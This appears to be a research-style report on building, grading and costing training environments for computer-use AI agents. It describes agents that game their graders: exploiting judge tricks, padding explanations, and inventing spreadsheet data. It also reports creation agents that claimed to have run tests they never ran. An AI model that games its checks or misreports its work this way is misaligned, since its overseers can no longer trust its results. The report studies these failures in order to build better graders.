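| True success rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Wrong share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 5% | 2% | 0 | 28% |
| 1% | 2% | 0 | 66% |
| 5% | 1% | 32% | 22% |
| 5% | 8% | 31% | 69% |
| 5% | 40% | 12% | 90% |

The last three rows use the Universal Verifier's error rates on its two test sets and WebJudge's on the 106 web attempts. They are only illustrations, because a beginner's failures may be easier to spot than the ones in those sets. But they show why a grader's accuracy on a benchmark where half the attempts succeed is a poor guide to how well it will work in training on hard tasks. When the agent succeeds 5% of the time, even a grader that never rejects a success can pass only about one in 360 failures if wrong rewards are to stay below 5% of all rewards.

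Training can tolerate many errors if they are random. A success then scores 1 − m on average and a failure scores f. Subtracting the group average preserves the difference between them, 1 − f − m, which is 0.98 in the first example. The 19 wrong rewards add noise but don't favour any behaviour, so the model still moves in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the scores on 40% of the questions in a mathematics training run. The model still reached 72% on a test, compared with 76% without the errors. But another model collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed.

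Errors that the agent can cause are much more dangerous. Suppose the 19 false passes all come from one trick, such as writing "everyone has been informed" in a note that the judge reads. Each use of the trick receives the same advantage as a real success. If training made both more common in the same proportion until every attempt passed, about 725 of 1,000 attempts would be genuine successes and 275 would use the trick. The real outcome could be worse, because the trick may work on every task and be reinforced each time, while a correct solution takes many steps that differ between tasks. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

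The survey describes a controlled test on arithmetic in which the grader always accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a grader without this flaw. When a trigger like this worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

More natural flaws have similar effects. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. They chose this task because a program can compute exactly which facts each decision depends on. One of their deliberately weakened graders checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Its score under that grader reached 0.94, while the true quality of its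 explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A meeting grader without the fifth check would have the same flaw, since it would reward an agent that emailed the whole company.

Agents can also find weaknesses in model judges. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing simulated environments, used its grader for training, and the agent began putting increasingly complex code into the text it wrote. The code overwhelmed the judge, which passed the attempts. Adding a general check on the style of the text stopped this. A stronger judge also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used medical and science questions, a model trained with a weak judge peaked at step 200, while one trained with a stronger judge kept improving to the end of the run.

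Evidence from computer use is thinner. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained the same phone agent with each of four graders. With the built-in code grader, which was the most accurate, the agent succeeded on 54.6% of the easy tasks. With the three model judges, it succeeded on 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9%. But the code grader also scored the final test, which probably favoured the agent trained with it. Two of the judges were equally accurate, and the one with fewer false passes gave the better result, but that difference disappeared on the full set of tasks at the end of training. Cui and colleagues trained a desktop agent with several judges, and all of them improved it. Their own judge, which can examine the machine, raised the agent's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than the next best judge did. So imperfect judges can improve an agent, at least in runs of this size.

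Developers can reduce false passes by making the grader stricter, but a stricter grader also misses more real successes. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined the votes of six judging methods. When a pass required three votes, 90.0% of passes were correct and the combination recognised 93.3% of successes. When it required five, 95.1% of passes were correct, but the combination recognised only 67.4% of successes. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, requiring five votes instead of three would lower the chance of recognising at least one success in a group of eight attempts from 32% to 24%.

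## What environments cost to build and run

AI developers build some environments themselves and buy others from start-ups, mostly under private contracts. The interviews by Barber and Denain are the best public source on prices. They questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, leading AI developers and newer AI developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. Four other people checked the findings. The figures are rough because the interviewees are anonymous, many of them sell environments, and some prices come from a single person.

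### What developers pay

A replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Environment companies hire programmers overseas to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the cost of a high-quality replica of a more complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, at around $300,000.

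Tasks cost extra. Several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task and said $20,000 was possible but rare. Two founders independently estimated that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Barber and Denain don't specify which kind of deal the other prices refer to, which makes those prices much less certain.

The work that went into OSWorld offers a rough check on the task prices. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), which presents a system that generates websites for training, puts that work at about 1,800 person-hours for 369 tasks, or nearly five hours each. Assuming skilled work costs $50 to $100 an hour, a task costs about $240 to $490 before the seller's margin, which is in the lower part of the price range.

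Spending more money doesn't quickly produce more good tasks. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck". Another founder's company could have earned more by producing tasks of the required quality faster. Companies can find experts easily enough but struggle to manage them and check their work, and one researcher worried that contractors have language models write the tasks. Graders also need many rounds of testing against reward hacking.

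Replicas have quality problems too. A researcher at an AI developer complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning they let a model write it without checking the result properly. If the Save button in a replica of an expense app doesn't save one field, every correct attempt fails and the agent can't learn the task.

### One task or several hundred

A coding environment often carries just one task, because setting up another is cheap. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of tasks drawn from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A model writes the installation instructions for each change, and the system runs the project's tests before and after it. The change becomes a task if at least one test fails before and passes after, and no other test breaks. Only 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the changes, passed all the filters, but the filtering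 was automated.

An application environment costs far more to set up, so the developer needs to spread that cost over many tasks:

cost per task = price of the replica / number of tasks + price of writing one task

Suppose a replica carries 200 tasks and each costs $500 to write. A $20,000 replica adds $100 to each task, for a total of $600. A $300,000 replica adds $1,500, for a total of $2,000. The number of tasks matters most for expensive replicas:

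| Tasks per replica | Cost per task, $20,000 replica | Cost per task, $300,000 replica |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,500 | $300,500 |
| 50 | $900 | $6,500 |
| 200 | $600 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $520 | $800 |

For the ordinary website, the tasks cost more in total than the replica once there are more than 40 of them. Even a free replica would lower the cost per task only from $600 to $500. For Slack, the tasks don't cost more than the replica until there are more than 600, so making the replica cheaper to build would help much more.

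Whether replicas really provide hundreds of tasks depends on what counts as a separate task. Turing's *Building Production-Grade Web Environments for Computer-Use Agent RL Training*, a vendor's description of one project, reports more than 500 tasks for simulated food-delivery and retail sites. These came from just over 100 templates, so many are probably variations on each other. CUA-Gym has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, an average of about 290, but most of the tasks use desktop programs such as spreadsheets. Judging by the dataset's categories, only about 4,400 tasks involve its 94 web replicas, or fewer than 50 per replica. Wang and colleagues say each environment could support thousands.

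Developers can also spread the cost over time. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy a website replica once and reuse it to train later models.

### What a poor task wastes

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate about $2,400 of compute per task. They work at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. They assume that one rollout will soon use 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, at $15 per million:

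- one rollout: 0.5 × $15 = $7.50
- a group of 64 rollouts: 64 × $7.50 = $480
- five uses of the task across research and production runs: 5 × $480 = $2,400

That is four times the cost of the $600 task and slightly more than the cost of the $2,000 one.

The developer pays for these 320 rollouts even if a bug makes them all fail, or if the grader rewards a trick and the training teaches the model to use it. Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should spend more on each task as compute costs rise.

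Whether paying more for better tasks saves money depends on the estimate of compute per task. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all $500 tasks are usable, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. With $2,400 of compute per task, each usable task costs (500 + 2,400) / 0.5 = $5,800 at the lower price and (1,000 + 2,400) / 0.9 = about $3,800 at the higher price. With $100 of compute per task, each usable task costs about $1,200 at either price.

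The true figure could well be lower than $2,400. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, though one reader replied that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The $15 in Mechanize's estimate is what customers paid for output from Grok 4, so it includes the seller's margin. Mechanize's estimate is also for coding. In computer use, many of the tokens are input from screenshots, and developers usually charge less for input than for output.

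Developers can also screen tasks with a few trial rollouts before committing the full amount. These will expose many tasks that the agent always passes or always fails, but not necessarily a loophole in the grader that the agent hasn't found yet.

Price alone is a poor guide to whether a task is useful. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), which describes a task generator from Amazon, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on several collections of office tasks, with eight rollouts per task. The model found 90% of the tasks from an earlier automatic generator easy, averaging at least 0.8, but the same was true of 66% of the tasks written by human experts. Only 12% of the expert tasks fell in the middle range of 0.3 to 0.8. AutoGym's own tasks did better in one configuration, with 35% in that range, and slightly worse in a harder one, with 10%. The agents mostly worked through software commands rather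 than a screen, and all the collections were harder for a weaker model.

### Prices during 2026

There is little public evidence of how the price of human-written tasks changed during 2026. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The price range Barber and Denain reported early in 2026 was still mostly below that, but the forecast period hadn't ended, and their interviews may have missed the most expensive private contracts.

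Generated environments cost far less:

| Product | Made by people | Generated by models |
|---|---|---|
| Website | About $20,000 (Kourabi and Patel) | $1.93 (*InfiniteWeb*) |
| Computer-use task | $200–2,000 (Barber and Denain) | $0.43 (Wang and colleagues) |

The $0.43 is $0.11 for model calls plus $0.32 for renting two virtual machines for 45 minutes to run the setup and test the grader. At that rate, all of CUA-Gym's tasks cost about $14,000. *AutoWebWorld*, which also generates websites, produced 11,663 recordings of successful attempts for $0.04 each, but an agent can learn from these recordings only by imitating them.

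The table overstates the savings. Its figures for human work mostly include wages, quality control and often a seller's margin, while its figures for generated work cover little more than model calls and machine time, and leave out the salaries of the researchers who designed the systems. A $1.93 website is also a much simpler product than a $300,000 copy of Slack. But even if supervision and repairs multiplied the cost of a generated task by 100, it would be $43, well below the lowest price in the interviews.

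Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies partly to turn environments into a commodity and push prices down. Investors still fund environment companies because they expect developers to pay for environments. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported one such investment in July.

### The cost of running many copies

Once the environment exists, the developer has to run a separate copy for each rollout. For a web task, that usually means a browser and a server with its database. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Huang et al., October 2025) cites about 6 GB of storage and one minute of start-up time for each copy of WebArena's shopping site.

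Most of that storage holds duplicate data. The site keeps several gigabytes in a single file, and starting the site changes a small part of it. Docker, the usual container software, then copies the entire file. Lu and colleagues switched to a different container system, called Incus, and a file system that copies only the changed blocks. They measured both systems on the same server:

| For each copy of the shop | Docker | WEBSERV |
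|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | 8.96 seconds | 1.78 seconds |
| Additional storage | 6.78 GiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory | 1.63 GiB | 1.74 GiB |

Docker took much less than a minute here, probably because the server had already loaded the files for earlier copies. WEBSERV could run more than 200 copies at once on a large server with 128 virtual processors. For 200 copies, Docker would need about 1.3 TiB of additional storage, while WEBSERV would need less than 6 GiB. But memory use didn't fall, and the agents in this study read a simplified text version of each page instead of screenshots.

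Later work also reduced memory use. In September 2026, Yan and colleagues let many rollouts share one running application while keeping each rollout's records, files and sessions separate. This used up to 9.2 times less memory per environment than Docker and completed up to 6.2 times as many rollouts in the same time. A small model scored nearly the same on OSWorld whether it was trained with sharing (26.0%) or without (25.5%). The method depends on finding everything a rollout can change, because one overlooked file would let rollouts affect each other.

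Full desktops need more resources. Aggarwal and colleagues ran over 400 environments at once on 1,600 processors, or about four per environment. Wang and colleagues rented virtual machines of that size for about $0.21 an hour. At that price, 320 one-hour rollouts would cost about $67, compared with $2,400 for the model's compute.

Real phones are much more expensive. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), a generator of imitation phone apps, lists a rental price of $0.17 a minute, or about $10 an hour. A round of 12,000 rollouts of about 14 minutes each on real apps would cost roughly $28,000, nearly all of it for device rental. The imitation apps run on the developer's own machines, which avoids the rental cost.

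They also respond faster, taking 0.42 seconds per interaction instead of 4.81. A complete rollout was only about twice as fast, presumably because the model still needed time to choose each action. When an application is slow to load, the chips running the model may sit idle. Developers can keep the chips busy by running more environments at once, but that takes more storage and memory.

Screenshots add to what the model must process, because the agent may need earlier ones to remember what it has done. Wang and colleagues keep recent screenshots and replace older ones with short placeholders. They also trained their agent to issue several predictable actions at once, such as selecting a field, typing and saving. This shortened its attempts by 33–45% and reduced the number of screenshots it needed, without lowering its success rate.

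Running costs can exceed the cost of generating tasks. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) describes a method for training an agent on one new application. On average, the method took 46.6 hours on three Nvidia H100 chips and $38 in calls to commercial models. Assuming each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the chips cost about $350, nine times as much as the calls.

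### Spending on environments and on compute

Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Anthropic's figure is about 5% of OpenAI's, but the companies differ in size and Anthropic had only discussed the spending.

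Actual spending may have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year under contracts signed in 2025, and forecasts that total spending by AI developers would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic started at $50 million and grew its spending at that rate, it would reach $150–250 million. Wing VC has a financial interest in this market because it invested in the environment company Bespoke Labs. At $20,000 each, 300 of OpenAI's website replicas would cost $6 million.

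These totals suggest that the largest developers could afford many more environments at current prices. Doubling a $250 million budget would add a cost equal to about 1.3% of OpenAI's projected compute spending. If environments are still scarce, it is more likely because good ones are hard to produce quickly, as Barber and Denain's interviewees said. In that case, cheaper generation would help these developers mainly if it also reduced the work people do to check the environments. A university group that can't pay $20,000 for a website would benefit from the lower price alone.

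## Converting existing software into environments automatically

To set up an application for training, someone has to write scripts that install and configure it, then start it and check that the right screen appears with the right data. A coding agent could write the scripts, and a computer-use agent could start and check the application. If agents can do both reliably, developers can get more environments by spending more on compute, without hiring more engineers.

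In *Gym-Anything*, released in April 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues tried this on a large scale. They say preparing one application by hand often takes an expert weeks. Their agents prepared 200 applications with more than 10,000 tasks, a collection called CUA-World.

### Choosing the software

The selection favours programs that support a lot of economic activity. Aggarwal and colleagues began with 894 US occupations and estimated how much each contributes to GDP from its number of workers and average wage. They then divided these amounts among programs:

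GDP of a program = Σ (GDP of occupation × c × k × s)

The sum runs over all occupations, where c is the share of the occupation's work that involves computers, k is the share of that computer work that belongs to the program's category, such as spreadsheets, and s is the program's share of its category. For example, suppose an occupation contributes $50 billion and does 60% of its work on computers. If 30% of that computer work is spreadsheet work and Excel accounts for 80% of the spreadsheet work, the occupation adds 50 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = $7.2 billion to Excel's total.

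Excel, Word, Chrome, Outlook and Visual Studio Code ranked highest. The ranking is rough because a language model with web search estimated k and s. Aggarwal and colleagues ask others not to cite the ranking.

A language model then picked substitutes for the high-ranking programs that couldn't run in a sandbox, an isolated machine under the developer's control. This produced a list of about 490 programs covering all 22 major occupation groups in the US classification, and the compute budget allowed for 200 of them. (Because of a bug, 53 of the 200 came from further down the list than intended.)

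### Building and auditing

Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, running in Claude Code, builds the environments. Given the name of a program, the agent reads about how people install and configure it, and looks for real data to put in the program, such as public brain scans for a radiology program. It studies similar environments and writes the three setup scripts described earlier, which install the software, configure it and prepare a task. Then it starts the program, checks the screenshots and fixes whatever went wrong.

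Some of the programs are business systems with a web server and a database. Each runs entirely inside one virtual machine, so resetting the machine also resets the records. This solves the problem of the leftover expense claim for any system the developer can host. Restoring a Linux or Windows machine with its memory takes about three seconds, compared with two to five minutes if it has to reboot.

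Without supervision, the agent often did this job badly. It left programs at a setup wizard, filled them with placeholder data, or reported tests it hadn't run. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect the agent loses track of its instructions after hundreds of thousands of tokens. One remedy was to tell the agent, each time it stopped, to reread the guidelines and finish anything it had skipped.

The other remedy was an audit. The creation agent must submit evidence, such as screenshots, logs and database query results. A second agent with the same tools checks this evidence against a list of requirements and can start the environment itself if necessary. It is instructed to ignore code comments, because they may be false. The creation agent fixes the problems the second agent reports, and the cycle repeats.

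Some of the faults would have ruined a task for training:

- A psychology experiment told the agent to respond with the arrow keys, but the program accepted only the shift keys. Every rollout would have failed.
- A network-analysis task asked for the number of DNS queries in a file and gave "19" as an example of the answer format. The correct answer was 19, so the grader would have rewarded copying.
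- An earthquake-monitoring environment came with no evidence at all. The audit forced the creation agent to start the programs and take screenshots, which showed that they worked.

The most common finding was milder. Many instructions listed every button to click, which left the agent little to work out.

After building each environment, the creation agent writes down what failed and what fixed it, in notes that later agents read. One agent discovered that a web platform's services have to finish starting before the browser opens, and later agents waited for them by default. A separate agent condenses the notes from time to time to keep them short enough to be useful. Aggarwal and colleagues expect each new environment to take less time as the notes improve.

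Audits found more problems when the auditing model was not the one that had built the environment. In a comparison on ten applications, both kinds of audit found all the critical faults, but a different model found 2.1 more problems per environment on average, mostly minor or moderate. In a laboratory system, for example, comments in the setup script attributed the patient data to international health statistics. The model that had built the environment accepted this, but the other model read the script and found a made-up list. Claude Opus both built and audited the environments in the main pipeline, so CUA-World probably still contains a fair number of such faults.

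Aggarwal and colleagues don't report what an environment cost to build or how many environments the auditor rejected. The closest figure they give is $16 to $18 for a commercial model to make one long attempt at a task in an environment. Building an application and auditing it several times probably costs more, but even 50 times as much would be under $1,000, compared with about $20,000 for a hand-built website replica.

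### Tasks and graders

Claude Opus wrote and tested only about five tasks per application, because doing this for every task would have been expensive. For each, it ran the software, found realistic data and checked the result. Gemini 3 Pro then used these tasks as examples to write about 75 more, without access to the software. Each prompt included all the task instructions Gemini had already written, to discourage repetition.

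On ten applications, 88.9% of the tasks written with examples started in the state that their instructions described, compared with 55.2% of those written without. The examples also made the tasks more realistic. With them, Gemini wrote Firefox tasks about searching for research grants for a development director, whereas without them it tended to write demonstrations of browser features, such as exporting a security certificate.

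Another model looked at the first screenshot of each task and discarded the task if the screen didn't match the instruction. A separate filter removed near-duplicates. Generating 80 tasks (five plus 75) for each of 200 applications would have made 16,000, and 12,103 remained, so the filters removed about a quarter.

The system grades the agent using facts it put into the starting state. In one task, the agent must add up a drone operator's flight time in October 2023. The setup script put two matching flights in the database, of 45 and 90 minutes, along with others from the wrong month or operator. The correct answer is therefore 135 minutes, which only the grader is given. A model turns the instruction and the hidden facts into a checklist with points for each item, much like the rubrics described earlier, and a second model checks the screenshots and marks the items the agent completed.

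A separate list covers cheating. If the agent invented its results or bypassed the program it was supposed to use, the score is zero.

On 60 attempts, this grader agreed with people 93.3% of the time. A model that gave a single verdict without the checklist agreed 81.7% of the time. Grading programs written by a model agreed only 43.3% of the time, mainly because they couldn't read the files the agents produced. Out of about 3,000 attempts, the cheating check flagged 21 high-scoring ones, six of them wrongly. None of the 15 real violations had a perfect score, so catching them didn't change the pass rate.

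### What a small model learned

To test whether CUA-World is useful for training, Aggarwal and colleagues had a small model imitate a larger one. The larger model was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It had up to four tries at each training task and produced about 2,000 successful attempts on roughly 10,000 tasks. The small model was Qwen3-VL-2B, which has two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On test tasks in the same 200 applications, the models scored as follows:

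| Model | Average score (of 100) | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B before training | 12.7 | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B after training | 22.5 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 19.3 | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.1 | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.1 | 22.6% |

Each doubling of the number of training applications, from 50 to 100 to 200, added about 3.5 points, and so did doubling the number of tasks per application. If adding applications kept helping at that rate, the small model would need about 3,600 of them to match Kimi K2.5, slightly more than the 3,400 or so that passed the sandbox filter. Three data points don't justify much extrapolation, and a model this small may stop improving sooner, but the estimate suggests that 200 applications is still a small number.

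Most of what the model learned was specific to the programs it had practised on. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained it on only a quarter or half of the 200 applications. On the applications included in training, it achieved 65–87% of the improvement that came from training on all 200, compared with only 22–27% on the rest. They note that larger models may generalise better, but they didn't test this.

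CUA-World also includes 200 especially long tasks, one per application. A coding agent designed them after studying how earlier attempts had failed. In a medical imaging program, for example, agents kept scrolling through a scan for the ideal slice and never placed the measurement. People checked that all 200 tasks were meaningful and started correctly. On Aggarwal and colleagues' leaderboard from April 2026, which predates much stronger models, GPT-5.4 did best, completing 27.5% of the tasks with up to 2,000 steps and no spending limit. With a limit of 500 steps and $5 per task, it completed 3%. Gemini 3 Flash completed 11.5% with 2,000 steps, and 14% when an auditing model checked its work each time it declared a task finished.

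Broken environments may cause some of the failures. In Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts across CUA-World, 23% of the steps involved obstacles such as rejected logins and unresponsive services, compared with 4% in its successful attempts. Either the agent or a bad setup script can cause these obstacles. Aggarwal and colleagues confirmed by hand that every application starts, but they didn't solve every task and can't guarantee that each one has a solution. Kimi K2.5 succeeded on only about a fifth of the training tasks, and it is hard to tell how many of the rest are broken rather than difficult.

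Imitation avoids this problem because the small model is trained only on successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning would waste rollouts on every broken task. CUA-World's results therefore show that agents can build environments good enough for collecting examples, but not how well those environments would work for reinforcement learning.

### Adding a command line

In one CUA-World task, the agent had to write an experiment in a psychology program's editor. It couldn't navigate the editor, so it opened a terminal and wrote a working script there. The script earned 87.5 points, but the cheating check reduced the score to zero because the instructions had specified the editor.

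Outside a test, a user might be glad if an agent typed a single command to make a change that would take dozens of clicks. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built environments that teach an agent when to take this shortcut, in *CUA-Universe*, a system released in September. The environments cover 16 desktop applications, eight from OSWorld and eight new ones, including the 3D program Blender and the audio editor Audacity. The agent can operate each application through the screen or through a command-line interface.

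The system works in three stages. In the first, App-Forge, a coding agent installs the application in a virtual machine, fixes problems until it starts, and saves the procedure so that others can repeat it. The agent then assembles the commands. Some applications, such as the media player VLC, come with their own, while others, such as LibreOffice, have a scripting interface that the agent can turn into commands. Where neither is enough, the agent writes a tool that edits the application's files. The 16 applications have about 404 commands in total, ranging from 10 for the email program Thunderbird to 46 for the image editor GIMP. The commands and the graphical interface work on the same project, and an adapter refreshes the screen after a command changes a file.

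The second stage, Task-Weave, starts from real files that a coding agent has downloaded, such as a budget spreadsheet or a 3D scene. Several agents explore each application, and a language model condenses their clicks into reusable operations, such as exporting a scene. The system chains these operations into tasks, using longer chains for harder ones. A review agent then opens the application and tries each task briefly. It rewrites or discards tasks that are impossible, ambiguous or already done at the start. This is a stricter test than looking at one screenshot, but the agent doesn't have to finish the task.

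In the third stage, Path-Steer, Kimi K2.5 attempts the tasks with hints about which parts are better done on the screen and which with commands. On 320 tasks, the hints raised the share of acceptable attempts from 44% to 51% and lowered the average cost per attempt from $0.31 to $0.26. The cost per acceptable attempt fell from about $0.70 to $0.51. A GPT-5.4 judge decided which attempts to keep. People reviewed 480 attempts that it had accepted and rated 475 fully successful and five partly successful.

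Shi and colleagues kept 4,923 attempts in total and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, to imitate them. Collecting the data required about 10,000 attempts, which ran on a single 128-processor server in about a day and a half. They then tested the model on 244 OSWorld tasks, using OSWorld's own graders:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Screen only | Screen and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7% | 24.6% |
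| After training | 23.4% | 40.2% |

With commands available, training raised the success rate by 15.6 points and nearly halved the number of steps. With the screen alone, it raised the success rate by 1.7 points, or about four tasks. The model learned to use commands and combine them with clicking, but hardly got better at clicking.

The model also learned mostly about particular applications. Half of the training data came from the eight OSWorld applications in the test. When Shi and colleagues trained only on the other eight applications, the success rate rose by 3.2 points, a fifth of the 16-point gain from the full training set in the same comparison. Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar share, 22–27%, for unfamiliar software. Both results come from small models that learned by imitation, but they make it more likely that developers of such models need environments for many different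 applications.

Shi and colleagues also wrote 160 new tasks for the eight non-OSWorld applications, which they designed to require both interfaces. Training raised the model's average score on these from 0.19 to 0.58. GPT-5.5 did best, with 0.77, and Shi and colleagues attribute its shortfall to the visual parts of the tasks. But all of its recorded actions were commands, so practice with the screen may matter less for applications that have good commands.

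That advantage doesn't extend to all software. *HybridCUA* (2026), which trains agents to choose between the same two interfaces, warns that the benefits depend on commands being available and stable. Shi and colleagues needed open-source or scriptable software, and all their environments run on desktop Linux. Each of their tasks stays within one application, whereas the expense claim involved an inbox, a bank and an expense system. Agents most need to use the screen in closed applications that have no commands, which are also the hardest to turn into environments.

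### The software that doesn't fit in a sandbox

Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model with web search check whether each program in their catalogue could run without outside accounts or special equipment. It judged each program by its most permissive version, such as a free simulation mode:

| Result of the check | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an account from an organisation | 4,651 | 28% |
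| Needs a free online account | 3,279 | 20% |
| Needs special hardware | About 661 | 4% |
| Passes | 8,013 | 48% |

Of the programs that passed, more than half then failed for other reasons, such as requiring a paid licence or having no graphical interface, which left 3,400.

Counting programs understates the loss, because much of the software that people use most at work is in the excluded group. The selection procedure made about 429 substitutions to arrive at its list of roughly 490 programs. A substitute may stand in for several originals, but most of the list probably consists of replacements. Aggarwal and colleagues name the Bloomberg Terminal, Salesforce and the hospital records system Epic among the programs they replaced. They also give LibreOffice Calc as the substitute for Excel and Firefox as the substitute for Chrome. (They don't seem to have applied this strictly, since CUA-World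 also contains tasks in Excel and Chrome.)

Aggarwal and colleagues call it an open question how well these substitutes prepare an agent for the originals, and nobody has measured it. The weak transfer to unfamiliar software is discouraging, but those results cover programs of every kind, and a substitute is at least the same kind of program as the original. An agent that has practised in LibreOffice Calc knows about cells, formulas and sheets when it first opens Excel. The gap between substitute and original is probably wider for a large system that each customer configures differently. A free medical records system can teach an agent to find a patient and enter a prescription, but the screens, terms and approval steps in a particular hospital's version of Epic will be different. Researchers could measure the transfer directly by training one model on the substitute and another on the original,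 then comparing them on the original.

The barriers also differ in how far money can overcome them. A university group may have to leave out paid software, but a large AI developer can buy Excel licences and Windows machines, provided the terms allow many copies. Few programs need special hardware, and developers can simulate some of it. Accounts are the main obstacle, affecting 7,930 programs, nearly half of the catalogue. For these programs, as with Gmail, somebody has to build a replica unless the owner provides a copy that the developer can reset.

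## Generating replica applications and tasks automatically

In 2026, several research groups had coding agents write replicas of programs that developers can't host themselves, along with tasks and graders for them. Wang and colleagues presented one of the largest results, CUA-Gym, in May. It has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of them web replicas and 16 of them real desktop programs.

### Writing the application

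To choose which applications to imitate, Wang and colleagues used O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and usage data from the Anthropic Economic Index. Their choices include Slack, Jira, Salesforce and Epic.

Three agents build each replica, and they communicate only through shared files:

- The planning agent studies the real product's documentation and screenshots. It then writes a specification covering the layout, the kinds of record the application stores, and a list of features in order of priority.
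- The developer agent writes the application from this specification.
- The testing agent opens the application in an automated browser and tries every button, menu and form. It reports faults such as a button that does nothing, or a change that appears on screen but not in the stored records.

The developer agent fixes the faults and the testing agent tests the replica again, until no serious faults remain. If the agents run out of rounds, the replica stays out of the collection until a person has reviewed it. The average replica has about 6,100 lines of code and 15 pages. The planning agent deliberately leaves out logins, payments and contact with outside services.

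All the replicas share one interface for controlling their state. A setup program can use it to add records, so the same mail replica can start with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another, without any change to its code. A grader can use it to read a list of every field that has changed since the start, except those that changed only because the agent looked at something. The interface also has a reset that restores the default data. As on the *OSWorld 2.0* sites, a session identifier keeps simultaneous rollouts separate.

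### Why a second agent writes the grader

For each task, a model first writes the instruction and describes what the starting state must contain and what the correct result is. To vary the tasks, it works through a tree of each program's features. The tree for LibreOffice Calc has 147 end points, such as conditional formatting. The system sends back instructions that are too similar to existing ones.

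A setup agent then writes two scripts. One creates the starting state, and the other creates the solved state, which is what a correct attempt would leave behind. A usable grader r must satisfy

r(starting state) = 0 and r(solved state) = 1

But a worthless grader can satisfy both equations. Suppose a single agent writes everything for a task about sending an email. Its script for setting up the solved state inserts a sent message with the identifier 901, and its grader looks for message 901. Both equations hold, but the grader detects only whether that script has run. When a computer-use agent later sends the email properly, the mail program gives the message a different identifier, so the correct attempt scores 0.

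Wang and colleagues saw similar failures in early prototypes, where the agent writing the grader could read the setup scripts. One grader set a variable to true to mark a chart as correct, without checking the chart, and then awarded points based on that variable.

In the finished system, a separate grading agent writes the grader. It receives the instruction, the context and a read-only view of the two states, but can't see the scripts. A program called the orchestrator runs everything on two virtual machines. It accepts the task if both scripts run, both equations hold, and a scan of the grader's code finds none of six known shortcuts. Otherwise the grading agent explains the problem, the setup agent revises its scripts, and they try again, for up to five rounds.

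One task, for example, was to store an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast in a workbook. The setup agent entered the pessimistic figures for both, so the solved state scored only 0.65. The grading agent pointed out the duplicate, and the task passed in the second round. An agent checking its own work might have repeated the mistake in the grader.

The two agents can still make the same mistake. Both read the same context, so if that context contains a wrong total, they will probably agree on it. The loop also tests the grader on only two states, whereas an agent in training produces many others.

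One of the example graders that Wang and colleagues print has this weakness. The task is to copy 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet, add formulas that check the currency conversions, and highlight the rows where the figures disagree. The grader counts the rows, the formulas and the yellow rows, and checks for a summary sheet and a pie chart. It doesn't compare the amounts with the PDF or check which six rows are yellow. An agent could invent all 50 expenses, colour any six rows yellow and score 1.0.

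### One mail task from start to finish

In an invented example, the task instruction is "Label the emails about the Harbour project's deadline as Urgent and forward the newest one to Maria."

1. **Context.** The task-writing model specifies an inbox of 20 emails. Three are about the Harbour deadline, and a fourth is about another project's deadline. It also records the correct result.
2. **Two states.** The setup agent injects this inbox into the mail replica on both virtual machines. On one of them, it also adds the labels and puts a forwarded copy in the Sent folder.
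3. **Grader.** The grading agent writes a program that requests the list of changes. It awards 0.2 for each correct label and 0.4 for the forwarded email, and gives zero if the fourth email has the label.
4. **Repair.** The solved state scores 0.8, because the setup agent labelled only two of the three emails. It adds the missing label, and the next run gives 1 for the solved state and 0 for the starting state.
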